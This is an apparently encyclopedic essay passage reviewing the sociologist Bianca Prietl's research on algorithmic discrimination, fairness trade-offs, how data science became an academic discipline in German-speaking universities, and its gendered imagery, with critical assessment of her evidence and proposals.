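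Her stronger example is AMAS, the Austrian employment service's algorithm. It calculated how likely job seekers were to find work and put them into three groups with different access to support. Mothers and older people got lower scores. More complete records would not have helped, because those groups had in fact found it harder to get jobs. Prietl argues that the discrimination came from a combination of the government's wish to spend money efficiently, a statistical model with group boundaries chosen to maximize overall accuracy, and past unequal treatment in the labour market. This explanation is better than the one from 2019 because it identifies decisions that somebody could have made differently.

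The 2023 essay makes a similar point about Amazon, which had to withdraw a recruiting program that favoured men. Its developers had trained it on ten years of applications, which reflected the choices of personnel staff who had preferred men. Prietl says improving bad data sets is not enough, because no data set gives a neutral view of society.

Technical repairs can still help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help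 from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. To find this fix, though, they had to ask why the costs differed, which is the kind of question Prietl accuses big data's advocates of skipping.

Fairness research has also gone beyond treating everyone alike, so Prietl's criticism fits the guidelines better than it fits the technical field. Some methods compare how often a program makes mistakes about different groups. But reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. For example, a program might assess two groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 20 people will go on to commit a crime. If it correctly flags 80 percent of the future offenders in each group and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else, its error rates are equal. But 40 of its 50 warnings are correct in the first group and only 16 of 32 in the second, so a warning is more reliable in the first group. More data of the same quality won't remove the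 conflict. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and Prietl is right that this question is political.

Bias has also turned up in newer, general-purpose systems. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced when it wrote résumés, and rated older men higher when it evaluated résumés.

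In *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und die Reproduktion von Herrschaftsverhältnissen*, a 2023 lecture for the Hans Böckler Foundation, Prietl called for first debating publicly where and how such systems should be used. She also called for rejecting data solutionism, the belief that problems of every kind can be solved by extracting the information hidden in data. She did not call for a general ban. In her view, decision systems could also serve democratic and emancipatory aims if people chose those aims openly.

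The difficulty is that when a society decides against a system such as Amazon's program, the decision goes back to the kind of personnel staff whose preference for men had shaped the data. Prietl's best answer, in the Basel essay, is that the authority of data and algorithms legitimizes past human decisions and makes them harder to contest. A rejected applicant can at least ask a manager for reasons, though many never get any. It is also much easier for an outsider to run thousands of test applications through a program than through a personnel department. Which of the two discriminates less and which is easier to correct probably varies by workplace, and finding out would take the studies of actual use that Prietl proposed.

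## The study of data science and the work on AI at Basel

In 2021, while still at Linz, Prietl turned from studying texts about data to studying the people who train data analysts. She and Stefanie Raible, a sociologist at the same university, examined how data science was becoming an academic subject in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Theresa Griesebner and Daniel Houben also worked on the project, The Politics of Data Science, which the Dr. Hans Messer Foundation funded. Data science is the analysis of large data sets with algorithms, often using machine learning, in which software infers rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies had practised it for years before universities set up chairs in it.

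### Seventy-one men and nine women

Universities in the three countries advertise professorships in the newspaper *Die Zeit*, so the researchers could collect every advertisement for a chair in data science from January 2015 to March 2021, 146 in all. The yearly number rose from 8 in 2015 to 28 in 2017, then more slowly to 32 in 2020. By mid-2021 universities had filled 80 of the posts, 71 of them (about 89 percent) with men.

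Data science went mostly to technical faculties. Seventy-five of the advertised chairs were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 13 more combined these with economics. Of the 92 degree programmes in 2021, 61 belonged to technical faculties, and 55 taught only computer science, mathematics, statistics and related data skills. Fifty-four chairs had a particular area of application, usually biology and medicine or economics, and only two of these were in the social sciences.

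The researchers also analysed the descriptions of all 92 programmes and interviewed 19 professors by video, for about two hours each. They sought out women, who made up 5 of the 19. They asked the professors about their careers, their idea of data science, their partners in other fields and what they thought of data science's critics. The interviews took place in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

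### A claim on every field

In *Claiming Universal Epistemic Authority*, Prietl and Raible (2023) used the interviews to examine how the professors justify their new discipline. People have epistemic authority on a subject when others accept what they say about it as knowledge. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn argued that scientists win this authority partly through boundary work, by which they distinguish their field from others. Prietl and Raible therefore looked at whom the professors compared themselves with, and how, rather than starting from a definition of data science.

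When the professors compared themselves with mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists, they stressed their contact with the real world. One said he would advise a "pure" mathematician with no interest in applications not to take his master's programme. Another, who had studied computer science, thought social skills mattered more in data science because she first had to sit down with other experts and find out what problem they needed to solve.

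Those other experts belong to what data scientists call "domains", the disciplines or industries that supply the data and the questions. The professors generally spoke of these experts with respect, but one said they sometimes seemed to have "blinders on", while data scientists built bridges between them. Another joked that very primitive methods were often enough to impress them.

When the talk turned to companies, the professors shifted their emphasis and distanced themselves from business. One contrasted the science behind her work with businesses that merely exploit data. Another pointed out that Google had dismissed a researcher over something she wrote, and said that he faced no such restrictions. Still, the professors envied the big companies' resources. They also kept their distance from public excitement. One recalled the belief, around 2010, that analysts could simply run the numbers.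 He said data science began when people relearned old statistical lessons about bias.

The professors also distinguished, within their field, between developing new methods and applying existing ones. They gave more prestige to developing methods, so those on the applied side had to defend their work. One of them said that people could perhaps develop methods alone in a little office at home, but had to work with others as soon as they wanted to use them.

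Prietl and Raible call this boundary work "relational" because data science looks practical compared with mathematics and purely scientific compared with industry. Together, these comparisons present a discipline that "has it all". The engineering generalists in Prietl's earlier interviews made much the same boast with the image of the egg-laying wool-milk-sow, an imaginary animal that provides everything.

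The second paper is a chapter in *Algorithmic Regimes* (2024), a book that Prietl edited with Juliane Jarke and four other researchers. In it, Prietl and Raible explain that data scientists think their methods work everywhere because they define the field by its tools, which do not depend on the topic. According to one programme description, data science can be used in almost all areas of human life, and one professor hoped that it would "radiate" into other degree programmes. Prietl and Raible warn that biologists or historians could be reduced to "mere" domain experts, that researchers might drop questions for which no good data exist, and that research without numbers could lose standing.

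The interviews clearly show that data scientists claim to be useful everywhere, but are weaker evidence that they claim authority over other fields. One professor said that the questions almost never came from the data scientist, and another needed medical experts to explain why values were missing from a hospital's data. Several expected data science to supplement existing research, not replace it. A discipline that gets its questions from other fields and needs their help to interpret the data could just as well become a service to them. Prietl and Raible quote these remarks themselves and present the consequences only as possibilities. To find out which is happening, they propose studying the fields where data scientists now work.

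They also suggest that the professors' self-criticism may be another strategy for winning trust. Perhaps it is, but if both boasting and modesty count as claims to authority, the interviews cannot show that a professor is not claiming it.

*Algorithmic Regimes* treats data science as part of a wider change. It uses the term "algorithmic regime" for an arrangement of people, software and habits that shapes how people produce knowledge and which claims they accept as true. The term builds on Foucault's "regime of truth", which Prietl had applied to big data in 2019.

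Jarke and colleagues use sorting to explain why such regimes are hard to inspect. Anyone who reads code can follow a simple sorting program, which compares two values and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. In machine learning, programmers specify how the software finds a rule, but nobody writes the rule itself. Critics therefore need to study the training data and the people who choose and use it.

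Two chapters by other researchers come closer to the studies of actual use that Prietl had called for. Katharina Kinder-Kurlanda and Miriam Fahimi contributed an ethnography of a team trying to make algorithms fair, and Stefanie Büchner and colleagues wrote about how German police use data or leave it unused.

### Data solutionism and the pioneer

In the 2026 chapter on datafication, Prietl returned to the same brochures and interviews to ask why enthusiasm for data persists despite so much criticism. Part of her answer is data solutionism, the belief that data are the key to every problem. Popular metaphors support this belief by describing data as a flood or as the new oil, as if data were a natural resource that nobody had made.

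An Austrian professor gave her a good example of a problem that data can solve. His team had used anonymized movement patterns from mobile phones to calculate how the coronavirus spread across a whole country, more precisely than had been possible before. A German colleague went much further and said data science could give a great deal back to humankind.

Prietl does not dispute that the phone study is a success. She objects to concluding from such cases that everyone has a duty to collect and analyse more data. Large data sets often contain too little about old people, poor people and people in the global South. Statistics are also missing on subjects such as access to abortion, or discrimination against queer and transgender people looking for a flat. The artist Mimi Onuoha represented such gaps with a filing cabinet of empty folders, labelled with the names of data sets that one would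 expect to exist. Enthusiasts usually treat a gap as a regrettable exception and ask for more data. Sometimes that is the right response, as with the skin cancer images, but it leaves open who decides what is worth recording.

Prietl's answer also involves the figure of the data scientist. In 2012 Thomas Davenport and DJ Patil called data scientist the "sexiest job of the 21st century" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They described a professional curious to make discoveries in the world of big data, and wrote of technologies for "taming" it. Prietl recognizes in this language the explorer and conqueror, whom earlier writers imagined as a white man subduing nature, women and colonized peoples. She finds a milder version in the programme descriptions, where the technical university in Regensburg, for example, invites applicants to "shape the (digital) progress of our society".

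Prietl sees the older image of the engineer return in data science. When engineering was fighting for a place in German-speaking universities in the late nineteenth century, its advocates presented the engineer as an inventor who expanded what was possible and drove society forward. They usually wrote of him in the masculine, often with metaphors of battle. She finds the same promise of progress in the new field, and the same wish to be scientific while mocking the ivory tower. The professors also rank methods above applications, which resembles the old split between theory and practice in engineering.

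The likeness is strongest for theory and practice, because the professors drew that distinction themselves. The evidence for the pioneer is weaker. "Discoveries" and "taming" come from an American business magazine, and an invitation to shape progress is quite different from conquest. The same invitation would also suit a degree in law or medicine. Prietl needs the history of engineering to interpret it as masculine, and she says that this coding is implicit.

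Data scientists talk about including women. Davenport and Patil wrote "him or her", and the Regensburg description uses a German spelling that covers both sexes. Prietl argues that such gestures change little because they direct attention to women's supposed lack of interest or failure to apply in sufficient numbers. Nobody asks whether the culture of the field contributes to the shortage of women. The engineers had also looked for the causes outside their profession.

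This is plausible, but Prietl quotes no professor on the point. Unlike the studies of engineers, the chapter does not compare different statements by the same person, and she and Raible do not list gender among their interview topics.

Prietl returned to the subject in *What makes data science 'sexy'?*, a 2026 article in *Big Data & Society*. The University of Basel gives its subtitle as "Progressive rhetoric and conservative masculinities in tech", which refers to the same contrast between inclusive talk and an old image of men.

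### Whether the image keeps women out

Prietl says that the masculine associations of data science help to explain why men dominate it. The project shows that the two occur together, but not that one causes the other. The programme descriptions address future students, but the 71 men and 9 women counted are professors, who chose their subjects long before the descriptions were written. Any effect of the descriptions would appear in the proportion of women among the students, which the published figures do not include.

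Prietl and Raible offer a simpler explanation in a footnote: most data science professors come from computer science, which might explain why most are men. Their figures support this only partly. Of the 40 professors whose degrees they could trace, 19 had studied computer science, alone or with another technical subject. Still, if women were 11 percent of the qualified applicants, nine women in 80 posts is about what even-handed hiring would produce. Imagery could still be part of the explanation, because an older image of computing may have kept women from taking the degrees that qualified those applicants.

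BCG's *Data Science Field Remains Unattractive to Many Female STEM Students* reported in 2020 that women made up 15 to 22 percent of data science professionals. It also reported that women studying technical subjects saw data science as more competitive than other jobs, and named this as one reason they turned away. BCG said the students were partly right, since many companies' analytics teams lacked a culture of collaboration. If so, an accurate picture of the job would put them off too. Carrigan, Green and Rahman-Davies study gender harassment in data science workplaces, which could drive women away however universities advertised the subject.

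A university could test this directly by showing prospective students different descriptions of the same programme, some with the language of pioneers and some without, and comparing how many women and men applied.

Comparing the women's answers with the men's in the project's own material would also help. One woman at a university of applied sciences said that she was definitely not among the top researchers who refine algorithms, and placed herself in practical applications and communicating results. The five women in the material are too few to show whether women more often end up on the less prestigious side of the field, but if they do, that would matter as much as the number of chairs.

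### Data scientists outside the university

The professors mostly hold permanent posts, and brochures exist to attract students, so neither is a good guide to ordinary work in the profession. Jingxin Tan and Tingting Liu studied Chinese data scientists, who often go by the title "algorithm engineer". In *Working Closely with Data*, Liu (2026) describes days spent cleaning data, building models and running repeated experiments. The workers jokingly call this "alchemy", because they keep adjusting settings and hoping for a breakthrough.

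They earn well and are proud of their work, but they joke that they will be delivering food after 35. Many know that their systems may replace other workers and conclude that everyone has to keep learning or be left behind.

These workers share the faith in progress that Prietl found in the brochures, but they seem much less sure of their own place in it. An alchemist fiddling with settings bears little resemblance to a conqueror. Liu studies labour and insecurity rather than gender, so the comparison cannot confirm or refute the masculine image. It does suggest that the image describes how universities and magazines promote the job better than it describes how people experience it.

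### Writings on AI

At Basel, Prietl has increasingly written explicitly about artificial intelligence, often for readers outside sociology. In 2024 she published "Hat Künstliche Intelligenz ein Geschlecht?" ("Does artificial intelligence have a gender?"), a four-page article in the journal of the Swiss Federal Commission for Women's Issues. Another piece that year, for the university's continuing education magazine, dealt with the material side of AI. The chapter on datafication also touches on this, criticizing the exploitation of workers and natural resources behind technologies that seem immaterial.

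Prietl had already asked questions about knowledge and power in big data, and she and Jutta Weber apply them to AI in their 2026 textbook chapter. Her 2025 chapter with Doris Leibetseder is about reproductive technology, not AI.

The harms Prietl writes about are mainly discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and the concentration of power. None of her titles in the University of Basel's list, which run from 2023 to 2026, concerns AI safety in the sense of keeping very capable systems under human control. The closest she comes to the subject is a footnote in the chapter on datafication, where she cites a 2024 article by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects current efforts to build general-purpose AI with traditions of eugenics. She gives it as a recent example of research that takes apart grand stories of technological progress, and does not discuss the argument further. The footnote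 shows that she sympathises with such research, but she does not take a position there on the risks of advanced AI.

### Three proposals

The chapter on datafication grew out of a 2023 lecture in Innsbruck and ends with three proposals. The first is to collect and use data for feminist aims. Prietl takes this from *Data Feminism* (2020) by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, which she had reviewed for the Freiburger Zeitschrift für GeschlechterStudien under a title calling for a politically engaged data science. Her example is María Salguero, who documents femicides (killings of women because they are women) in Mexico, where the authorities do not.

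The second proposal is to think about technology collectively. Prietl would begin by asking what a society cares about and which technologies, if any, it wants for that purpose, whereas the ethics guidelines address individual developers. "Care" here includes attention to how people and other living things depend on one another. The third proposal is that as many people as possible should help shape digital projects, especially members of groups that are seldom heard.

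The first proposal is the most concrete because of Salguero's work, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of Prietl's critique. Prietl says openly that feminist data practices should use the symbolic authority of data. Salguero's records are persuasive partly because people treat numbers as facts, a habit Prietl has spent years questioning. The best defence is that Salguero does not hide that she has a purpose, so critics can argue with her choice of cases and definitions.

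Prietl says less about how the other two proposals would work. Participation would be a real change for a system like AMAS, the Austrian employment service's algorithm, because job seekers could object before anyone used it. But job seekers want support, while a government may want to save money, and Prietl does not say who should decide if they still disagree.
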